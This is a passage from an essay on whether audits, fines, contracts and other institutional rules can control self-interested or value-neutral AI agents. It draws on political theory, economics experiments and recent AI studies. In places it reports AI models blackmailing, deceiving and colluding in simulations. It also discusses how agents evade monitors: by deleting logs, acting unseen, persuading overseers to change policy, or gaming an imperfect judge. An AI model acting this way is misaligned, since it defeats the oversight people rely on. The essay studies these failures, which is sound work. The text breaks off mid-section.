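# When competence without aligned values is enough for AI decision makers

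## The claim that good rules can do without good motives

Most institutions do not rely entirely on the goodness of the people who run them. A bank makes two employees sign for a large payment, a tax office audits returns, and voters can remove a government they dislike. These are procedural rules, which govern how people make, check, reward and punish decisions, and they do not require the decision maker to share the goals of those who wrote them. Political thinkers and economists have long claimed that well-made procedural rules can get good outcomes even from decision makers who care only about themselves, or who do not care about the outcome at all, so long as they are competent. Competence here means the ability to achieve a given goal, whatever the goal is, so a skilled embezzler counts as competent.

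The claim matters more now that people hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Agents built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, can buy, sell, negotiate and write software with little supervision. Developers try to give these agents aligned values, meaning that the agents' own goals match those of the people they act for. Nobody yet has a fully reliable way to do this or to confirm that it worked. If good rules were enough on their own, the lack of such methods would matter much less.

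### Hume, Kant and Madison on motives

The classic statement of this claim is in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume reported a maxim among political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who acts only from private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. Without such arrangements, these writers held, citizens have no security except the goodwill of their rulers, which amounts to no security.

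Hume endorsed the maxim but also called it "false in fact". He thought it could still be a sound rule of design because people are generally less honest in public life than in private. In his view, honour restrains a person acting alone, but a member of a party can count on its approval for anything that serves it, and soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways just over half the members, the whole body acts as though it had no honest members, even if many of them are honest.

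As The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* recounts, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan later argued that designers should assume people are knaves as a precaution, because even a few acts of knavery in politics can do very large harm. This argument holds even if nearly everyone is honest.

Immanuel Kant went further than either. Critics had said that a republic would need a nation of angels, because selfish people could not maintain such a demanding constitution. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace between states, Kant replied that the problem of organizing a state can be solved even for a race of devils (more familiar in English as a "nation of devils"), "if only they are intelligent". He described the problem as designing a constitution for a multitude of rational beings who all need general laws for their preservation, but each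 of whom secretly wants to exempt himself. The constitution must make their private intentions check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such intentions. Each devil is then a good citizen "even if not a morally good person".

Kant's argument depends heavily on how he describes his devils. They need laws to survive, so the argument doesn't cover a devil strong enough to live without them. They check each other, which assumes that no single devil can overpower the rest. And they are intelligent, because a stupid devil might break a law that it is in his interest to keep.

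The American founders tried to build such a system. According to the National Constitution Center, Alexander Hamilton took Hume's line about knaves directly from the essay. The fullest design is in the newspaper essays that Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to urge New York to ratify the proposed constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (6 February 1788), Madison explained how to keep the branches of government from taking over each other's powers. Members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay. Each office holder needs the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The strongest branch, which in a republic is the legislature, should be split into two houses elected in different ways. Madison described this as using rival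 interests to make up for "the defect of better motives". He wrote that the great difficulty is that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself.

Within two weeks of that essay, which on its own could pass for a constitution for Kant's devils, Madison published two more in which he asked for something better than devils. In *Federalist* No. 55, he granted that human depravity calls for some distrust, but insisted that other human qualities justify esteem and confidence, and that republican government presupposes these qualities more than any other form does. If people were as bad as the constitution's most suspicious critics claimed, he argued, only despotism could restrain them. In *Federalist* No. 57, he wrote that a constitution should aim first to find the wisest and most virtuous rulers, and then to take precautions that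 keep them virtuous in office. He listed both noble and base ties between a representative and the voters. The representative probably has some of the merits the voters saw in him, and feels some gratitude for the honour. Vanity attaches him to a system that gives him a share in its distinctions. He has to live under the laws he passes. Above all, he faces frequent elections, without which Madison thought the other ties "very insufficient".

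So the tradition contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Kant predicted that an institution would work even if everyone in it were a knave. Madison advised designing institutions as if everyone were a knave, so that they would survive if some people were, but he also counted on some people being virtuous.

Hume's own best example partly supports Madison. Hume observed that the House of Commons could seize any power it wanted, since it alone granted money and the royal veto had become a formality. It held back because the crown had many offices to give out, and a grab for power would have gone against the interests of most members. But the offices alone did not win the votes. Hume wrote that the crown prevailed "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

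### Self-interested and value-neutral decision makers

Knaves and devils want things for themselves. A decision maker can also lack aligned values by having no stake in the outcome, and rules that restrain self-interested agents may be useless on it.

A self-interested agent does whatever benefits it most, and follows rules only when doing so benefits it. A value-neutral agent has no stake in the outcome, and carries out its task and the rules as given. Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of buying surgical gloves. The hospital is the principal, the person or body an agent acts for. A self-interested buyer would take a supplier's bribe, or some equivalent for an AI system, if it expected to get away with it. The hospital needs audits and penalties to guard against this. A value-neutral buyer would refuse the bribe because it has no use for it. But if its instructions mentioned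 only price, it would buy the cheapest gloves and keep buying them after they began to tear. Threatening it with a fine would change nothing. The hospital would instead need better instructions, someone to report the torn gloves, and some check on the people who give the orders.

Max Weber's ideal bureaucrat carries out an order he thinks mistaken as conscientiously as one he supports. The nearest equivalent for AI comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak wants AI systems to follow a detailed specification the way a good professional follows a code of conduct, even when the professional believes that breaking it would serve the greater good. Under his proposal, humans write the rules and decide when to change or break them. The system follows the specification exactly where it is clear, and otherwise does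 what ordinary people, such as jurors, would find reasonable.

Barak acknowledges that such a system could never act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He also acknowledges that nothing in the approach prevents somebody from writing a specification that orders maximum harm. He still thinks the approach is worthwhile, partly because he expects humanity to be able to survive even a superintelligence with bad aims.

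His agent is not perfectly neutral, though. To read a rule as a reasonable juror would, it needs some of a juror's moral sense, so it relies on some values where the specification is incomplete.

Designers may also be wrong about which kind of agent they have, because a language model that has learned to follow instructions can look value-neutral for a long time. But *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception when these seemed useful for reaching a goal, even while acknowledging that policy forbade them. Clearer instructions would have helped little, since the models had understood the ones they had.

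### How a rule changes a self-interested choice

With game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, we can say exactly what a rule must do to a self-interested agent. Suppose two AI trading agents, A and B, have agreed to swap goods. Each can send what it promised (cooperate) or send rubbish (defect). Each cell in the payoff table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

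| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

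Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Competence doesn't help, at least if the two will never meet again. The better the agents are at working out which choice benefits them most, the more reliably they end up with 1 each.

Suppose anyone who sends rubbish must now pay a fine of 1.5. Defecting then yields 1.5 against a cooperator, less than the 2 from cooperating, and −0.5 against a defector, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both agents do best to cooperate whatever the other does, even though their motives haven't changed. The fine is a simple example of what economists call a mechanism, a set of rules that turns agents' reports and actions into outcomes, rewards and penalties. The rules are now incentive-compatible, meaning that each agent's best choice for itself is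 the choice the designer wants.

Mechanisms can also make honesty the best strategy, even for a purely selfish person. A seller who wants to know what a painting is worth to each bidder can sell it to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the painting at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 pays 7 whether they bid 8 or 10, so bidding below 10 saves nothing, and a bid of 6 loses the painting and the gain of 3. Bidding above 10 risks paying more than the painting is worth to the bidder.

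Pierucci and colleagues give the general formula for fines. Write $a$ for the combination of everyone's actions, $u_i(a)$ for agent $i$'s ordinary payoff and $S_i(a)$ for the sanction on that agent. Its payoff under the institution is then

$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a).$$

The designer finds the outcome that is best for the group, works out the most any agent could gain by being the only one to depart from it, and sets the sanction for departing higher than that. No agent can then gain by departing alone, so the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. In the trading game, the gain from departing is 3 − 2 = 1, so any fine above 1 is enough.

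Pierucci and colleagues write that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, which means it is best whatever the others do, but their inequality shows only that compliance is best when the others comply. Suppose that an honest trader who meets a cheat ends up with −2 instead of 0, and that the fine is 2. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 2. But if the other agent defects, cooperating yields −2 and defecting yields −1, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Which one the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, eliminating mutual defection as an equilibrium takes a fine above 3, three times what the formula requires.

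Fines are only one kind of mechanism. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in social dilemmas, covers four others: repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts.

### What the claim needs in order to hold

The trading example works only if somebody can tell rubbish from proper goods, the agents mind paying the fine and cannot dodge it, and honest trade is worth having. In general, good rules can do without good motives only under conditions like these.

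The rules must distinguish good conduct from bad. In the scheme of Pierucci and colleagues, an automated monitor checks logs of the agents' actions and messages against a published list of forbidden acts. An agent can therefore do harm without penalty if the harmful act leaves no trace in the logs or is not on the list. Adding a measurable target only partly helps, because an agent can learn to meet the target without serving its purpose. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) also reports a proof that when a contract is incomplete, meaning that it cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter, no mechanism fully eliminates the gap between self-interested play and the best outcome.

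The consequences of breaking a rule must outweigh the gain for the particular agent making the decision. Unlike in a textbook game, an AI system's payoffs are not given. A fine matters to an agent that wants money or what money buys, and suspension matters to one whose goals require it to keep running. Pierucci and colleagues argue that human institutions rely heavily on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so formal sanctions must provide all the deterrence. If they are right, penalties copied from human law may well be too light, because those penalties have only had to deter people, most of whom would feel bad about stealing anyway.

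The larger aim is to make compliance the rational choice "regardless of internal dispositions", but that is not quite right as it stands. The formula subtracts a sanction from a payoff, which works for an agent with almost any goal, provided the sanction hinders that goal. A value-neutral agent has no goal and so no payoff to subtract from, and the designer has to rely on good instructions instead.

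The agent must also be unable to escape or rewrite the rules. Kant's devils each look for a private exemption, and Hume worried about the House of Commons because it "can only be confined by itself". An AI agent might delete a log, act where no monitor is looking, or talk the people in charge into changing the policy. This condition is in tension with the claim's call for a competent decision maker, because escape also requires competence. The agent has to be able enough to do the job and understand the penalties, but not able enough to evade them. The range of ability that meets both conditions depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the decision maker and those who check it.

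Finally, the rules must serve a good purpose. Incentive compatibility guarantees that agents do what the designer wants, but the designer may be wicked or mistaken. A cartel that fines its members for cutting prices can have perfectly incentive-compatible rules. (Pierucci and colleagues have used fines for the opposite purpose, to stop AI firms from colluding in a simulated market.) Hume therefore judged a constitution by whether the way it divided power made each body's separate interest agree with the public interest. For Kant, the purpose came from reason, which uses selfish inclinations as a means to the rule of law. In both cases, somebody other than the knave or the devil supplies the purpose. Good rules may let a decision maker do without good motives, but whoever writes the rules must either have good motives or answer to people who do.

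### Who holds the claim for AI, and who denies it

Pierucci and colleagues make this claim in nearly its strongest form. They regard training as too weak to guarantee good conduct once a model has goals of its own, and would rely for that guarantee on monitoring, adjudication and enforcement around the model while it runs. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies the same economics inside a single AI system, whose parts would compete for computing resources under rules that make good behaviour the most advantageous option. Chai remarks that property rights make theft more expensive than trade without making people less greedy. But he concedes that no institution guarantees the best result, and that good design can at most make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

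Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues that the danger of AI takeover comes more from poor institutions than from the values of AI systems. If AI agents could own property and trade, he argues, the great majority would do better by dealing with humans than by attacking them, however odd their goals. Barak makes a version of the argument for the value-neutral case. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, his 2026 comment on the AI company Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model Claude to have, he argues that models need laws just as people do, especially as they get smarter, because people can debate a law, settle on it and then all follow it. He is closer to Madison than to Kant, since he adds that character and values matter too, above all in situations that no rule foresaw.

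Those who deny the claim think that a sufficiently capable agent will defeat any rule it does not endorse. The argument was already familiar on the forum LessWrong in 2011, when a reply to the question *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* described rules as obstacles that a machine built to maximize some quantity will try to overcome, and will overcome if it is smart enough. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would have to get its abilities by searching for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that such a search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes exempts today's language models, which in his view get their abilities mainly by imitating people, though developers now add growing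 amounts of reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward and is much closer to what he fears.

Even Byrnes's ruthless agent responds to incentives. If it cares only about not getting caught, it will tell the truth whenever it expects a lie to be caught, as Kant's devils would. But Byrnes doubts that people could keep catching an agent much cleverer than they are. Barnett's favourite example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and gets more of them through honest trade than through theft. That example assumes an agent of roughly human ability, so to that extent the two sides are describing different agents.

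## Audits and penalties

In the trading game, an agent that sent rubbish paid the fine every time. Real enforcers miss many offences, so a self-interested agent weighs a sure gain against a penalty it may never pay. To deter it, the penalty has to be larger, and somebody has to look for offences.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), worked out how much larger penalties must be when some offences go undetected. He saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind, because in his account offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources on something else.

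Suppose that an offender has income $Y$ once he has pocketed the proceeds, that the authorities convict him with probability $p$, and that conviction costs him $F$. Writing $U$ for the value he puts on any given income, his expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-F) + (1-p)\,U(Y).$$

The simplest case is an offender who is indifferent to risk and cares only about his average income, so that $U(Y)=Y$. His expected utility is then $Y - pF$. If the offence brought him $g$, he would have had $Y-g$ by staying honest. Honesty is the better choice when $Y-g > Y-pF$, or

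$$pF > g.$$

In words, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain.

Suppose the hospital's AI buyer is self-interested and can skim 1,000 dollars from an invoice. Auditors check one invoice in 25 and detect skimming in 80% of the skimmed invoices they check. The chance of detection is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, so to deter skimming, the penalty, including any money the buyer must return, has to exceed 1,000 / 0.032 = 31,250 dollars. If the auditors checked half of all invoices, the chance would rise to 0.4 and any penalty above 2,500 dollars would be enough.

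Raising the probability $p$ of catching and convicting an offender requires police, judges and juries, whereas raising the fine $F$ costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the product $pF$, the cheapest policy is to cut $p$ almost to zero and raise $F$ enough to keep $pF$ the same. He thought this helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

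Larger penalties can replace frequent audits only up to a point. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is enormous. Experienced judges also tend to believe that certainty of detection deters more than severity does, and Becker proved that if they are right, offenders must like risk. A 1 in 100 chance of losing 100,000 dollars and a 1 in 2 chance of losing 2,000 both cost 1,000 on average, but someone who likes risk prefers the first. Nobody knows in general whether an AI agent will like risk, so a designer would also have to measure that. Penalties are also limited by what the agent can pay, since an agent with only 5,000 dollars cannot pay a penalty of 31,250.

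Becker also counted the cost of punishment to the rest of society. A fine transfers money from the offender to someone else, so its net cost to society is about zero. Prison requires guards and buildings, so it hurts taxpayers as well as the prisoner. Suspending an AI agent is more like prison, because the hospital loses its buyer until the suspension ends.

### Auditing officials, and auditing the auditors

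It is hard to measure whether audits reduce theft in practice, because thieves conceal what they take. More audits may not help even in principle, because if the auditors are corrupt too, an official who steals may only have to share the proceeds with them.

The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about 8,800 dollars for its project, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the labour. A project ordinarily had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the villages had won the money but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that the central audit agency would certainly audit them and read its findings aloud at an open village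 meeting.

To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig core samples from the finished roads and estimate the materials in them. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also built test roads to see how much material is normally lost in honest construction, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village claimed to have spent.

About 28 per cent of spending on the main road items was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, and about 19 per cent in villages that were. Across his estimates, Olken put the reduction at about eight percentage points, or some 30 per cent of the missing money, although one estimate was only 4.8 points and not statistically significant. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they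 also visited during it. An earlier working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, concluded that the savings more than paid for the audits.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, which Olken attributes to the difference between being audited and being convicted. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural lapses, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which looked suspicious but did not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case, so a thief mainly had to fear embarrassment and losing the next election. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6 per cent of the money would go missing in those villages. The audits therefore raised the chance of an inspection to 100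 per cent but raised $p$ by much less, and $F$ was small for anyone who did not need votes.

Officials also adapted to what the auditors could check. Anyone can look up the price of gravel, and even in villages without audits the reported prices were close to the real ones. All the theft was in the quantities. Under audit, project officials gave more jobs to their own relatives, which the auditors did not examine. (Relatives may of course have been better workers, but Olken reads the change as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another.)

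He also tried having the road's future users monitor the spending instead of auditors, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no measurable effect on the total amount missing. Labourers have a good reason to notice when their own pay is short, but everyone would rather leave the job of checking the materials to someone else.

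Brazil offers a test of the penalty rather than the audit. The federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, and the constitution limited mayors to two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors could be voted out at the next election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports to compare first-term and second-term mayors. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less, and the difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish. Second-term mayors were not chosen at random, and they might have stolen more because they had more experience, but Ferraz and Finan checked for differences in ability and experience and still found the gap.

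In both countries a government agency did the auditing, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported a violation therefore risked losing the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent.

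The researchers changed auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their emissions. Because every plant in this half got all the changes, the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects. But it shows that the earlier audits failed even though the auditors were competent to measure pollution, because it was in their interest to report what the client wanted.

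Auditors are self-interested agents too, so somebody has to design their incentives. This includes auditors of AI developers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) argues that they need rewards for staying vigilant, because their incentive to look hard can otherwise decline.

### Fines in a simulated market

One way to avoid the problem is to use an auditor with no interests, such as a fixed program that checks public data. In *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026), a companion to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues built one to police collusion among AI-run firms.

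Collusion is a natural test because pricing software can collude without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review the earlier findings. Automated repricing was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace by 2016. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin cautioned in 2023 that some of these results may come from programs exploring too little rather than from sophisticated collusion. In 2024, Ryan Lin and colleagues put language models in charge of two firms selling two goods. When each firm could make a different good more cheaply, the models quickly divided the market, and in all ten runs each firm ended up with a near-monopoly of the good it made more cheaply.

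Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same setting, a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. They instructed each firm to maximize long-run profit. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025, acted as the firms and played against copies of themselves and against each other. The firms could not communicate, so any collusion had to develop through how much they produced.

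The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each firm's prompt banned collusion and market division and warned that its decisions might be monitored. The third had enforcement. Before the firms made any decisions, the system published a rule graph, which lists the legal states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including routes back to good standing.

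Each round, a detector compared the public record with fixed thresholds. It looked for firms that changed output in step, firms whose outputs stayed suspiciously similar, goods that one firm dominated, and firms that specialized too heavily in one good. The detector contained no language model, so firms could not persuade it. When the detector opened a case, a second program checked that the rule graph allowed the sanction, applied it, and recorded it in a log that nobody could edit. A first offence brought a warning. Later offences brought fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and a firm that persisted could lose several rounds of production. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards lighter penalties.

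The researchers scored each run by comparing the market with its competitive equilibrium. Tier 0 means no more specialization or concentration than in that equilibrium, and tier 4 means severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
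| Mean total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models, but the written ban did not reliably reduce it. Grok-4 Fast colluded less after reading the ban (its mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.93 to 3.60).

The Indonesian audits apparently worked by threat alone, but the enforced rules also relied on actual penalties. The system took action in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, as firms kept breaking the rules despite being penalized.

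Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a version of Becker's condition. They write that collusion stops being profitable when $pS \geq \Delta\pi$, where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from colluding, $p$ is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction within the monitoring period, and $S$ is the expected loss from that sanction. The left side covers the whole monitoring period, but the right side covers only one round. If the period lasts five rounds, a firm can collect the extra profit five times before it pays once, so the right side should be the gain over the whole period. A 35 per cent fine in every colluding round leaves a firm with 65 per cent of its colluding profit, so it deters only if collusion raises profit by less than about 54 per cent. Above that, deterrence depends on the higher fines.

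It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under the enforced rules received a notice every round with their status, their penalties so far and explicit advice to diversify across goods, while firms under the written ban got the same general text each time. A fourth regime with the personal notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The detector and the score also use the same measures of concentration and specialization, so a firm that learned to avoid the detector would improve its score even if customers gained nothing. Profit fell by about 16 per cent, which suggests that competition did increase, though fines may account for part of the fall.

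In the simulation, two firms sold two goods in a market where everyone could see every quantity, and no firm could form a side agreement, hide its output, or leave and return under another name. A real competition authority spends most of its effort obtaining the kind of record that this detector already had. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want tests with more firms and with open communication. The experiment provides good evidence that language models told to seek profit respond to enforced rules more than to written ones, but little evidence of how often a real enforcer would catch them breaking the rules.

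### Training a model and its auditor together

A fixed program cannot judge whether a proof is sound or advice is honest. That takes an auditor with judgement, and the auditor also needs a reason to use it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers.

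Suppose the solver gains 1 from passing off a guess as a sound answer and loses 4 if the auditor exposes it. By Becker's condition, the auditor must check more than a quarter of answers to deter guessing. But the auditor loses 1 for each check and gains 10 for each guess it catches, so checking is worthwhile only when more than one answer in ten is a guess. If the solver guesses less often than that, the auditor does best to stop checking, and the solver then does best to guess again. In the only equilibrium, the solver guesses at random 10 per cent of the time and the auditor checks a random 25 per cent of answers.

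In general, let $g$ be the solver's gain from a bad answer and $F$ its loss if caught. Let $R$ be the auditor's reward for a catch, $c$ the cost of a check and $d$ the extra penalty for challenging a good answer. In equilibrium,

$$p_{\text{check}} = \frac{g}{F}, \qquad p_{\text{good}} = \frac{R-c}{R+d}.$$

The solver's penalty $F$ does not appear in the second formula. If $F$ doubles from 4 to 8, the auditor checks half as often and the solver guesses as much as before. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. It arises because the auditor chooses $p$ here, whereas the state sets it in Becker's model. To reduce guessing, the designer must change the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the reward for a catch to 20 halves the guessing to 5 per cent. The paradox does not arise if an authority can commit to a fixed rate of checking, as Olken's audit agency did. In laboratory versions of the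 game, people inspect less when penalties are higher, but offenders respond to penalties more than the formula predicts.

No fixed set of rewards keeps both models at good answers with little checking, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming, as a solver and an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. The computer then ran the program against the correct tests, and training adjusted both models according to the outcome. A separate controller switched among eight tables of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good results under the designer's own scoring, which ranked an undetected error as the worst outcome.

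The share of held-out problems for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 per cent. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, it stayed at about 60 per cent, so the relative reduction against the best alternative was 52 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems that the models had not trained on, the share was 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent under a simple fixed scheme, a relative reduction of 32 per cent.

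One of the fixed schemes failed as the theory predicts. As correct programs became more common, its auditor gained too little from checking them, and by the middle of training it chose not to challenge in 99.7 per cent of cases.

Much of the gain came from declining problems, however. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed on 85 per cent, about the same as the original model. At least for these problems, it had learned only when to decline. It chose well, since it failed on 99 per cent of the problems it would have skipped. But it skipped so many that it solved fewer problems in total than the solver trained under the simple fixed scheme, and it scored worse on the designer's own measure. A solver rewarded for declining without an auditor did worse still, because it declined all 400 problems. Each scheme had only one main training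 run, so the exact percentages may not hold up.

### When nobody can settle the dispute

Programming suits this scheme unusually well because running the tests shows who was right. An obvious objection is that the scheme assumes a reliable way to settle disputes, which is the hard part of alignment. If we had one, many training methods would work, and nobody would need to care what the model values. People worry about a model's values because they cannot always check its answers.

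Agarwal and colleagues reply that the judge can be unreliable, provided it condemns bad answers more often than good ones. Suppose it condemns a bad answer with probability $t$ and wrongly condemns a good one with probability $w$. Leaving aside the solver's own honest mistakes, Becker's condition becomes

$$p\,(t-w)\,F > g.$$

A penalty that also falls on good answers gives the solver less reason to produce them. If the judge condemns 70 per cent of bad answers and 30 per cent of good ones, the penalty must be 2.5 times as large as it would be with a perfect judge, and if the rates are 55 and 45 per cent, it must be ten times as large.

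They also propose sending the judge every challenged answer and a random sample of those the auditor let pass. If the judge finds an error in the sample, both the solver and the auditor are penalized, so the auditor cannot do well by simply letting everything pass. The repeat measurements in Gujarat served the same purpose. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a proof by the economist David Rahman that planting occasional violations can keep a monitor honest.

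This answers the objection when the judge's mistakes are random, but it is much weaker when the solver can learn which mistakes the judge makes. A solver under pressure to avoid penalties will drift towards bad answers that look good to this particular judge. For those answers $t$ may fall below $w$, and a heavier penalty then makes matters worse. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the error rates can shift as the models adapt, and that their scheme "does not solve the problem of obtaining reliable supervision". The difficulty is not limited to their design. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies on the cautious assumption that agents settle on a bad equilibrium when several are possible, and leaves noisy or partial checking as an open problem.

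### What an AI system has to lose

The word "penalty" meant different things in the two AI experiments. In the simulated market, the penalty was a number in the prompt. It mattered because the same prompt told the model to maximize profit, and a model with other instructions might have ignored it. In the solver's training, the penalty was a change to the model itself that made similar answers less likely in future. Agarwal and colleagues say that the solver need not think about rewards at all. The training process takes the place of the weighing that Becker attributed to the offender.

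Training penalties therefore work even on an agent that wants nothing, while fines do not. But the penalties stop when training stops. A model that has learned good habits may keep them, while one that behaved well only because it could tell it was in training no longer faces a penalty for behaving badly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest combining the two by using the record of cases and fines from a running market to retrain the firms' models.

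To penalize an agent already at work, the enforcer has to take away something the agent needs to pursue its goals, such as money, access to tools or customers, or permission to operate. The penalty must also keep affecting the agent that committed the offense. If a suspended agent can restart under a new name, it loses only what was tied to the old name. If a thousand copies of a model are running, it is unclear whether punishing one deters the rest.

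A fine also cannot take more than an agent has. If its assets are worth $W$ and the chance of detection is $p$, fines cannot deter an offence that gains it more than $pW$. The hospital's buyer, with 500 dollars in its account and 1,000 to gain, would skim the invoice even if detection were certain, as long as it could keep what it took. The hospital could require a deposit of 5,000 dollars. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the buyer's expected loss would be 2,000 dollars, which is more than it would gain. But because the buyer has only 500 dollars, someone else would have to provide the deposit.

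In practice, the penalty will usually fall on the company that built or runs the agent. A fine on the company doesn't change the agent's own payoff, but it gives the company a reason to choose a better model, watch it more closely or limit what it can spend. Deterrence then depends on how well the company controls its agent. Unlike most AI systems, a company certainly has something to lose, and existing law provides ways to take it. But penalizing the company has the same weakness as the audits in Gujarat if the company chooses and pays whoever checks the agent. And if the harm could exceed the company's whole worth, the penalty is again limited, because the owners can lose no more than they have invested.

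## Contracts, reputation and legal rights

A penalty can take only what an agent already has, but rules can give the agent something to lose by making honest dealing worth more than cheating. Markets are the usual example, since a baker who cares only about money still has to bake bread that people will buy. Economists usually attribute this to how well buyers and sellers pursue their own interests, but a well-known experiment suggests that much of it results from the rules of the market.

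### Traders that bid at random

In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded an unnamed good in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and they trade whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each seller knew only their own costs, and each buyer knew only what the good was worth to them. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place, and asked Sunder to enter one too.

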